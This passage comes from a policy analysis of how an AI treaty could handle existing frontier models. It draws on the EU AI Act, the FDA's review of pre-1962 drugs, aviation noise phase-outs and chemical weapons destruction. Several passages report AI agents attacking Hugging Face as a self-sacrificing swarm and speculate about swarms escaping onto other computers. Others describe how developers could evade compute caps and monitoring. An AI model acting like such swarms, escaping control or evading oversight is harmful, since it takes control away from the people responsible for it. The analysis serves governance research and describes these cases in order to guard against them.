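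The excuse for missing records does not mention the safety duties, so a developer that has lost its training logs must still test a systemic-risk model and protect its weights. Treaty drafters could sensibly copy this division between record-keeping and safety duties, because missing records make it harder to describe how a model was made but do not prevent anyone from testing it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, left the deadline for older models unchanged. It entered into force on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems that are part of products already subject to EU safety law. The amended Article 111 also gives providers of generative systems marketed before August 2, 2026 four more months to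 start marking the systems' output in a machine-readable form.

The same article treats older high-risk systems more generously than older general-purpose models. The new rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer's recruitment software could therefore remain exempt indefinitely if nobody redesigned it, while an unchanged language model gets two years to comply.

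Enforcement has begun, but it has not yet tested the treatment of older models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to September 1 and says they went to more than 30 companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. The Commission cannot penalise developers for missing the deadline for older models until August 2027, so nobody will know before then how strictly it reads the excuse for those models. A model released in July 2025 will be two years old by then, and its developer may have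 retired it without ever complying.

### The review of drugs approved before 1962

American drug regulators have reviewed existing products much more thoroughly. From 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world, Congress required evidence of effectiveness as well, including for drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved for safety.

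About 4,000 of these drugs were still on sale. Companies also sold thousands of "me-too" drugs without any approval because these drugs resembled approved ones. By 1969 there were about five me-too drugs for every approved drug, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973).

Congress gave companies two years to gather evidence, but the FDA took longer to organise the review. When it ordered companies in 1964 to report on their approved drugs, the industry did not comply and challenged the order in court. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment, known as the Drug Efficacy Study. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, thirty panels of six experts examined the evidence that companies submitted and rated each use of a drug as effective, ineffective or somewhere in between.

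The panels delivered their first reports in October 1967 and their last in April 1969, covering about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies. According to the Supreme Court, they found that 70 per cent of some 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA's own history puts the share of uses rated less than effective at only 40 per cent, but it also records that few drugs passed on every claim.

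Turning the ratings into decisions took much longer. The FDA gave the maker of a "probably effective" drug another twelve months to find evidence and the maker of a "possibly effective" one six months. Companies could keep selling the drugs in the meantime. In February 1972 the agency still had not evaluated 814 of the 2,824 reports. The American Public Health Association sued, and in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972) a federal district court in Washington held that the FDA had extended the grace period far beyond what Congress intended and decided to set a deadline for the remaining evaluations.

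Companies were meanwhile suing the FDA for going too far. In the *Hynson* case, the Supreme Court allowed the agency to withdraw a drug without a hearing if its maker had no adequate evidence to present. The justices thought "only paralysis would result" if the FDA had to fight for each drug separately in court. Hynson, which made a drug for premature labour, had submitted enough evidence to get a hearing.

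The 1962 law also contained a grandfather clause, which exempted some drugs that had never needed an application. In *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals*, decided with *Hynson*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA should decide first which drugs qualified, subject to court review. An AI treaty could give its technical body the same role in disputes over which models count as existing.

By 1984, twenty-two years after the law, the FDA had finished 98 per cent of the work. It judged about a third of the drugs ineffective, which would be roughly 1,100 of the 3,400 formulations the panels covered. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision as recent as May 2026, on a hormone combination whose file dates from 1976. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines, and the agency's policy is to let those drugs stay on the market until it decides.

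A long provisional period would be more dangerous with AI models than it was with the old drugs. The drugs had passed a safety review, so the main risk of waiting was that patients would take something useless. An AI model above the threshold may have passed no outside review. But an AI agency would have far fewer cases, and it could save time as the FDA did. The panels assessed drugs by class, and the FDA applied each finding to the me-too drugs as well. Reviewers of AI models could treat a base model and its post-trained versions as one family, though they would still have to test any version whose abilities differed.

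### How long the queue would take

Suppose the agency has S reviewers, N models to review, and needs w person-years for each. If all reviewers work full time, the queue takes

T = N × w / S years.

The table uses S = 36 because the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. No established figure exists for how long a full review of a frontier model takes, so the table uses one, three and six months per model. It assumes teams of six, the size of the drug panels. The numbers of models are the forecasts for the end of 2028 given earlier.

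| Models in the queue | One month each | Three months each | Six months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 (median forecast above 10^26 FLOP) | 1.1 years | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 103 (low forecast above 10^25) | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 165 (median forecast above 10^25) | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 306 (high forecast above 10^25) | 4.3 years | 12.8 years | 25.5 years |

If each review takes three months, the six teams can review 24 models a year and would need almost seven years to clear the median queue. Both figures are optimistic because they leave out any other work the reviewers have. The AI Office also has to supervise new models, and a treaty body would face another queue whenever it lowered the threshold.

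The agency could shorten the queue by reviewing each company's models together, because a company usually protects all its models in much the same way. Suppose the 165 models come from 30 companies, roughly the number that received the first EU requests. If a third of the work on each model concerns shared security and safeguards, the agency can do that part once per company. This would shorten the queue from 6.9 years to 5.

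Hiring would help more. To finish 165 three-month reviews in two years, the agency would need 124 reviewers. At $300,000 a year per reviewer, each review would cost $450,000. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the chip rental for State A's model, but about 7.5 per cent for a model that only just exceeds the threshold. The agency could charge developers a fee, as the FDA has done for new drugs since 1992. The AI Act's new Article 64(3) promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Funding may be less of an obstacle than recruitment, since the companies under review want to hire the same people.

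Many models would be out of date before they were reviewed. A model placed at random in the seven-year queue would wait about three and a half years on average, and its developer would normally have replaced it by then. A ban on larger runs would slow this turnover, but at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, new models trained with 10^25 FLOP would match State B's model after about two years and State A's after about three and a half. A slow review could therefore be pointless unless the threshold were also lowered, since refusing an old model achieves little once anyone may lawfully train an equally capable one.

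The order of the queue therefore matters more than its total length. If the agency starts with the models trained with the most computation, six teams can review the ten largest in five months. Computation is an imperfect guide to danger, so the agency could also run a few days of standard tests on every declared model and move any unexpectedly capable one up the list. The smallest models would wait longest, and some developers would retire theirs before the agency had to review them.

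### Refusing a licence

If the agency refuses to license a hosted model, the company can stop serving it the same day. Inspectors can easily check that the public has lost access, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the company still uses the model internally or has kept a copy of the weights. A refusal should therefore specify whether the company must also stop using the model itself and delete the weights. If the model can do much of the company's research, ending public access alone would remove little of the advantage the company gets from it.

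The EU can already take existing models off the market. In September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

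Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The AI Act's safety duties apply to open-weight models that carry systemic risk, but a recall order could only make the developer take down its own copy and stop companies in the EU from offering the model. People who had already downloaded the weights would keep them and could remove any safeguards the reviewers had required. Inspectors could still stop the model's use on large clusters.

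Suppose reviewers find the same dangerous ability in State A's hosted model and in an open-weight model from State B. If both are denied a licence, State A's customers lose their service while State B's model remains available, even inside State A. State A will say that the refusal has made nobody safer. If the agency accepts this and licenses both, a developer can protect a dangerous model from refusal by publishing its weights. It would be better to judge the hosted model on its own abilities, and to penalise any developer that publishes weights after governments announce the review.

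Testing the open-weight model would still be useful. If it can help people make a pathogen, for example, governments can tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. If it can find flaws in widely used software, its makers can look for the same flaws and fix them.

A more general objection to licensing after the fact is that reviewers will not dare to refuse a model with millions of users. Those users would notice the loss immediately, while the harm that a refusal is meant to prevent may never have happened anyway. The company would sue, and its government might depend on the model too. The drug review partly supports this objection. The FDA failed to withdraw some drugs even though their manufacturers had not requested a hearing within the thirty days allowed. The court in *Veneman* wrote that it could not understand the agency's concern for manufacturers who had known about the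 requirement for at least four years.

But the FDA eventually rejected about a third of the drugs, including some that sold well. In 1969 it moved to withdraw Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics that made up a sizeable share of the drug company Upjohn's American sales. Upjohn sued and lost the following year. The withdrawal was easier to accept because doctors could prescribe other antibiotics. Users of a refused AI model would likewise find it easier to switch if they had a good model below the threshold and several months' notice, although a dangerous enough model would have to be withdrawn sooner. The American government's export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 show that a government will sometimes take a leading model away from the public.

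Much depends on what happens if reviewers do nothing. The FDA had to act before a drug left the market, so delay favoured the companies. A treaty could instead make every provisional permission expire after, say, eighteen months unless the agency grants a licence. Officials who were reluctant to refuse a popular model would then have to sign a decision that it was safe enough to keep. They might simply extend the deadline, as regulators often do, so extensions should need the consent of other member states, including State C, which would have no model of its own to protect.

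Reviewers would probably deny licenses outright to few of the most popular models. They could more easily require the developer to limit access to a model or stop training it further, which most users would hardly notice.

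## Limiting how existing models may be used and changed

Use limits would let State A keep its 5×10^26 FLOP model but restrict what State A does with it. Negotiators could also set a date for retiring the model. Each limit could apply to all existing models or form part of an individual licence.

### MIRI's cap on post-training

The most detailed rule is in Article IV of the MIRI draft, which lets states keep running existing models but caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose this rule because developers have published the weights of many models above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for new training, and governments cannot recall them. Governments have a better chance of stopping large modifications than ordinary use, because large modifications take far more computing power.

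A developer needs no permission for post-training of up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 FLOP and the cap of 10^23, its government must report the run in advance, with all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints, pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities, and authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology.

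Under Scher and colleagues' hardware assumptions, 10^23 FLOP takes about 28,000 H100-hours, or $56,000 at $2 an hour. This cap is the same for every model, so it restricts the largest ones most. It equals 3 per cent of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, 0.1 per cent of that used for State B's model and 0.02 per cent of that used for State A's.

Each training step also takes more compute in a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful attempts. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes another six. If State A's model has two trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, the cap allows about six billion tokens, or about 300,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the same cap would allow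 its developer about 17 million attempts.

The cap has a safety drawback, because it also limits the post-training that developers use to fix faults and teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Six billion tokens are enough for most of these fixes, but not for thoroughly updating State A's model, so its knowledge of the world would gradually become outdated.

Negotiators would need to tighten the draft in several places. States must move any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, but a cluster of exactly 16 can perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so its owner could exceed the cap within three months without registering anything. State A's model is too big for such a cluster, since its weights fill four terabytes and 16 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. A smaller open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120B would fit.

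Article IV also applies the cap to each run separately, with no rule for adding runs together. A developer could do a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP without asking permission, and use nearly ten times the capped amount in total. Inspectors might argue that the series was a single run, but they wouldn't need to if the treaty set a cumulative limit, counted from the registered weights.

Finally, a developer could do most of the computation outside the training run. It could have the model attempt millions of problems, which counts as running the model rather than training it, and then train only on the best solutions. State A could argue that producing these examples was not part of the training run because it changed no weights. The European Commission's method would close this gap by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

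### Whether the cap still holds in 2026

The cap would only just prevent some very valuable post-training. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. The company later reported using 512 chips for 198 hours. At half their 8-bit peak speed, the chips would have performed 3.6×10^23 FLOP, but chips are often idle during reinforcement learning, so the true figure may have been lower and close to the cap. The training raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, from 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

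Much smaller training runs can also improve a model. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model above MIRI's threshold, on only 1,000 worked solutions. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and used at most about 2.5×10^19 FLOP. That is 1/4,000 of the cap, so the run would need no approval under the draft. The model's AIME score rose from 27 to 50 per cent. When the researchers made it reason for longer before answering, the score reached 57 per cent with no further training.

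These results are for mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answers, and post-training may do less for abilities that are harder to score. They still show that a cap on training computation misses a good part of what a developer can get out of an old model. Scher and colleagues partly foresaw this, writing that a major innovation in using inference or fine-tuning could endanger the agreement with little warning. They saw early signs of one in OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, but thought their draft would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

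Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control inference for any model that could substantially automate AI development, as well as for models that are dangerous merely to run. Models that could automate AI development may well come first. In September, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly able to help build their successors. In November, the evaluation nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

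Existing models have not yet automated all of AI research, and some of the acceleration depends on large experiments that the MIRI draft would forbid. But Scher and colleagues' reasoning implies that a treaty signed in 2029 would very likely need limits on running models as well. The post-training cap would still be worth keeping because it prevents large reinforcement learning runs on the strongest existing models.

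### Caps on the computation used to run a model

A model with two trillion weights uses about 4×10^12 FLOP for each token it produces. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 4×10^15 FLOP, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 4×10^17. A treaty could limit the length of each answer, but a developer could evade that limit by splitting a hard problem into short tasks and passing notes from one to the next. A limit on total computation would be harder to evade.

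Suppose State A runs its model on the 50,000 H100s that trained it. Chips usually work less efficiently when they produce text than when they train. At a tenth of their 8-bit peak speed, these chips would produce about 2.5 million tokens a second. If each agent (a copy of the model that works through a task by itself) produces 50 tokens a second, State A could run 50,000 agents continuously. Under a cap of 5,000 chips, it could run 5,000 agents.

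Such a cap would be meant mainly to limit what many agents can do together. In the September essay, Amodei describes the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A post-training cap would not stop such an attack, because the agents do their damage while running. A cap on chips would make the initial swarm smaller, but it could not limit agents that had escaped onto other people's computers.

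Inspectors could enforce the cap by licensing facilities to run existing models and comparing the weights on their machines with the register. MIRI suggests that the treaty body might also restrict the bandwidth between chips, which matters far more for large training runs than for most ordinary use. The cap should be set in H100-equivalents, or it would loosen as chips got faster. Better software and compressed weights would still let the same hardware run more agents each year.

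The cost to State A's developer would be lost sales and higher prices. Its government might care more about losing national power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. More chips let a country run more AI researchers, more workers across the economy and, if necessary, more agents for the armed forces. An equal cap for every state would remove much of that advantage. State A would find it easier to accept a cap that covered only its developer's internal use and not its service to the public, but inspectors would then have to know what each chip was doing.

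### Keeping existing models out of AI research

An existing model can undermine a training threshold without its weights changing. If it discovers a better training method, developers could use less than 10^25 FLOP to build a model as capable as State A's. The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting the research. Its Article VIII covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or drastically reduce the computation they need, regardless of who develops the methods.

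Scher and colleagues would enforce the research ban through intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument gets weaker once a company can run 50,000 agents that do much of the same work while only a few employees know about it.

A treaty could instead restrict the use of models in research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe two ways to do this. Under a six-month lag, for example, a company may use only models at least six months old, or models no more capable than those it had six months ago. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen level of ability. They compare both with a cap on the share of computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, and would ideally combine a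 cap with a lag or freeze.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping such research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power. In its example, a company spends 64 per cent on such research and 19 per cent on serving customers. The cap would move most of the research share to serving customers, safeguards and safety work. The cap is therefore cheaper than switching chips off, although the company would give up progress that it expects to pay for itself later.

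Enforcing any of these rules requires knowing how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Enforcing a ban on even one model therefore requires auditing all of the company's chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, type of work, user, model and data, and that independent auditors check the logs. They think the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

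An error of that size would be acceptable for a 15 per cent cap, but it is far too large for MIRI's post-training limit. If State A has 50,000 H100s, 6 per cent of them is 3,000 chips. Those chips could perform about 9×10^25 FLOP by training for a year at half their 8-bit peak, which is 900 times the post-training cap, so inspectors would still need to examine individual training runs.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. Companies have long used models for routine tasks such as filtering data and speeding up calculations on chips, and the same code can be used to run a safety experiment or to build a more capable model. If the ban covered only the developer's own staff, another company could do the research through the developer's public service. Extending the ban to customers would require the developer to monitor what they do, which would reduce their privacy.

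### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

One company has begun to limit how its own models may be used. In the September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. "Pacing" did not mean halting training. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

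Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused some training. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development. Fortune described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the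 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, while its current models remained available. The Straits Times adds that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

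Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees, mainly because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The table compares Lifland's median estimates with Larsen and Dean's estimate for their cap. All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Lifland stresses that the figures for the waiting periods are uncertain, and they also assume that the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

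| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pre-training postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous abilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate |
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |
| 15 per cent cap on research computing from January 2027 | A year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

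Lifland also thinks the risk will stay high without many years of slowdown, and that the United States cannot slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is much shorter. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research now and negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the premise that careful companies can make the risk very small. Anthropic hopes to pull competitors towards better safety practices by leading the industry, but Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's lead also makes competitors race harder, and that its best practices are still inadequate.

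*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had criticised the September plan on other grounds. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it, but evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may end up like the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The November essay partly addresses this by proposing mandatory tests and a government power to block models. But until a legislature acts, the 14-day wait and the delay are voluntary steps by one company, and the longer wait is only a proposal.

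Even if it became law, Amodei's waiting period would do little to limit existing models under a treaty, because it works by delaying each new model. State A's present model would have finished a 90-day wait years before the treaty entered into force in 2031, and State A could then use it for research indefinitely. Only a much improved post-trained version would have to wait again. To limit a fixed set of old models, negotiators would need a freeze or a cap instead.

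### Bans on copying and transfer

A ban on transfer would stop State A from giving its model to an ally, selling the weights or publishing them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". Copying is harder to ban, because a company loads a new copy of the weights each time it starts running the model on another group of chips. A treaty would instead have to restrict copies to registered sites.

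Inspectors could check those sites for unexplained outgoing traffic and limit how much data may leave, since text takes up far less space than weights. At 25,000 tokens a second, a site with 500 H100s sends out only about 50 kilobytes of text a second. If the limit were set at that rate, a thief would need two and a half years to smuggle out four terabytes of weights, or about eight months if they were first compressed to a quarter of their size. A single site with all 50,000 chips would need a limit a hundred times higher, which would let a thief take the uncompressed weights within ten days. Using smaller sites therefore slows theft over the network, but it also creates more copies of the weights that someone could carry out on a disk.

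The restrictions would make the developer's service somewhat slower and less reliable, because companies place servers near their customers and keep backups. They would also come too late for open-weight models.

Some of a model's ability can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek post-trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. State C could do the same with answers bought from State A's public service and stay below the threshold. State A could forbid this in its terms of service and look for customers who collect answers in bulk, but it could not reliably distinguish them from ordinary heavy users.

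### Retirement by a date

A sunset would end the exemption on a fixed date, regardless of the model's condition. Aviation has the best example of a successful sunset. In 1971 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first noise standards for jets. ICAO introduced stricter standards for designs submitted from October 1977 but let airlines keep flying the older, louder jets, known as Chapter 2 aircraft.

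In October 1990 ICAO's assembly agreed on how to end this exemption. Governments could start to ban Chapter 2 aircraft on April 1, 1995, but were to let each one fly until it was 25 years old. From April 1, 2002, they could ban them all. The European Union followed this timetable. The United States moved faster, and from the start of 2000 it banned Chapter 2 jets weighing more than 75,000 pounds. Airlines could meet the interim requirements by cutting their fleets of these jets by 25 per cent by the end of 1994, 50 per cent by the end of 1996 and 75 per cent by the end of 1998. Starting in November 1990, Congress also barred airlines from importing more of these jets, so they could not add to the exempt fleet.

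The American phase-out finished on time. The Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the number of people exposed to serious aircraft noise fell from about 2.7 million in 1990 to under half a million in 2000, largely because of the phase-out. But many airlines fitted their old jets with hushkits, devices that made the engines just quiet enough to meet the standard. In 1999 the European Union (EU) moved to restrict these modified aircraft. The United States, whose companies made most of the hushkits, complained to ICAO, and the EU repealed its rule in 2002.

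State A could retire its model in similar steps, going from 50,000 chips to 37,500 in the first year, 25,000 in the second, 12,500 in the third and none in the fourth. Customers would have time to move, and inspectors would see early on whether State A was complying. The developer might ask to keep the model after removing its dangerous abilities, much as airlines kept jets by fitting hushkits. Negotiators should be wary of such a request, because fine-tuning can often restore suppressed abilities.

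Airlines accepted the phase-out partly because they could buy quieter aircraft that were better in other ways too. State A could not replace its model with another of the same size, since the treaty would ban the training run, so its developer would have more reason to lobby for an extension than the airlines did. Warships under the Washington Naval Treaty are a closer match in this respect, because the navies scrapped many of them and could not build replacements.

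States have also agreed to destroy weapons they could not replace. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on April 29, 1997, gave its members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. They had to destroy 1 per cent of the most dangerous category within three years, 20 per cent within five and 45 per cent within seven. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, including some 40,000 tonnes in Russia and 28,000 in the United States. Members also declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified that most of them were destroyed, according to Scher and colleagues.

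Members could extend the deadline by at most five years, to April 2012, but Russia and the United States both missed the extended date. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, after spending roughly $40 billion. The treaty survived the delays because inspectors could see the declared stockpiles shrinking and the other members preferred late destruction to none.

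Deleting an AI model takes minutes and costs almost nothing, so a state would have no technical excuse for missing a deletion deadline, but it could secretly keep a copy. Inspectors faced a similar problem in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Other countries helped to destroy them under international supervision. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of what Syria had declared, but they could not be sure it had declared everything. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Concealment would matter even more for AI models, because a state that hides a tenth of its chemical weapons still ends up with fewer of them, while a single hidden copy of a model preserves all of its capabilities.

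A hidden copy would still be less useful than one held openly if inspectors monitored all large clusters, because State A could run only a few agents without risking discovery. Negotiators could also make states less tempted to hide a copy by having them seal the weights in jointly guarded storage instead of deleting them, so that State A could recover its model if the treaty collapsed. The storage would need at least two keys, held by rival states, and a notice period before anyone could open it.

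## Estimating how long an exemption keeps the leader ahead

State A's advantage from its exempt model ends once other states can build an equal one below the threshold. How soon that happens depends mainly on how quickly developers learn to get more out of the same amount of training. Published estimates of that rate range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, State A's model would stay ahead for from one year to more than five. If the treaty also stops research into better training methods, the model stays ahead until State A retires it.

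### How an existing model helps its owner

State A's most direct advantage is that its model can do work that no model trained below the threshold can do yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it completes half the time. For the best models, that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months, so a three-month lead means handling tasks nearly twice as long. A model's owner can also use it more heavily than customers can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

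State A can also improve the model through post-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a developer can make this change to a base model it already has. A cap on post-training would limit later gains of this kind.

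The model can also help State A's researchers find better training methods. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

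The true uncertainty is larger than that interval. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which negotiators would need to predict how long a leader stays ahead.

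Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's finding implies. A model's ability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If computation grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. If labour and experiments matter about equally, that faster growth in efficiency takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the present labour multiple at roughly ten because further improvements get harder to find, and Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve.

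Kwa (2026), of METR, uses a different method and reaches a more cautious figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the newer code is as good and as concise as the older code, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

If Cotra is right that improvements get harder to find, a company can sustain a faster pace only if its AI keeps getting more helpful. Under a treaty, State A would use the same model year after year, so the boost to its research would fade unless post-training made up for it. Limiting the computing power for experiments would also weaken the boost. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, cutting that computing power to a quarter would halve the rate at which State A improves its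 methods.

State A can also use its existing model to write training data for new models. Epoch AI thinks that better data may account for most of the efficiency gains usually credited to better algorithms. Suppose State A wants to train a new model with 300 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens, which takes just under 10^25 FLOP. Running on 50,000 H100s, its existing model could write 2.5 million tokens a second and finish the training set in less than a month, using about 2.2×10^25 FLOP. If the treaty counts that computation as training, as the European Commission's method does for private synthetic data, the new model is well above the threshold. If the treaty counts it as ordinary use, State A may train the new model.

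Money is another factor. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. A treaty would stop State A's developer from spending its revenue on a larger training run, but the developer could still buy chips for experiments and for running its model. Kumar and Manning assume in their forecast that 60 per cent of AI computation in 2025 and 2026, and 70 per cent in 2027 and 2028, goes to uses other than training released models.

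Customers also provide feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead of open ones through online reinforcement learning, which keeps adjusting a model in response to its users. This is a form of post-training, so a tight cap would prevent most of it. State A's developer could still study what its customers ask for and apply this to its next small model.

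### The catch-up formula

Let R be the existing model's training computation divided by the threshold, and let g be the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. After t years, a run at the threshold produces as good a model as a run g^t times larger would have produced with the old methods. It matches the existing model when g^t = R, which happens after

t = ln R / ln g

years. For State A, R is 50. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a new model at the threshold matches State A's after 3.9/1.1, or about 3.6 years. State B's model, with R = 10, keeps its lead for about 2.1 years.

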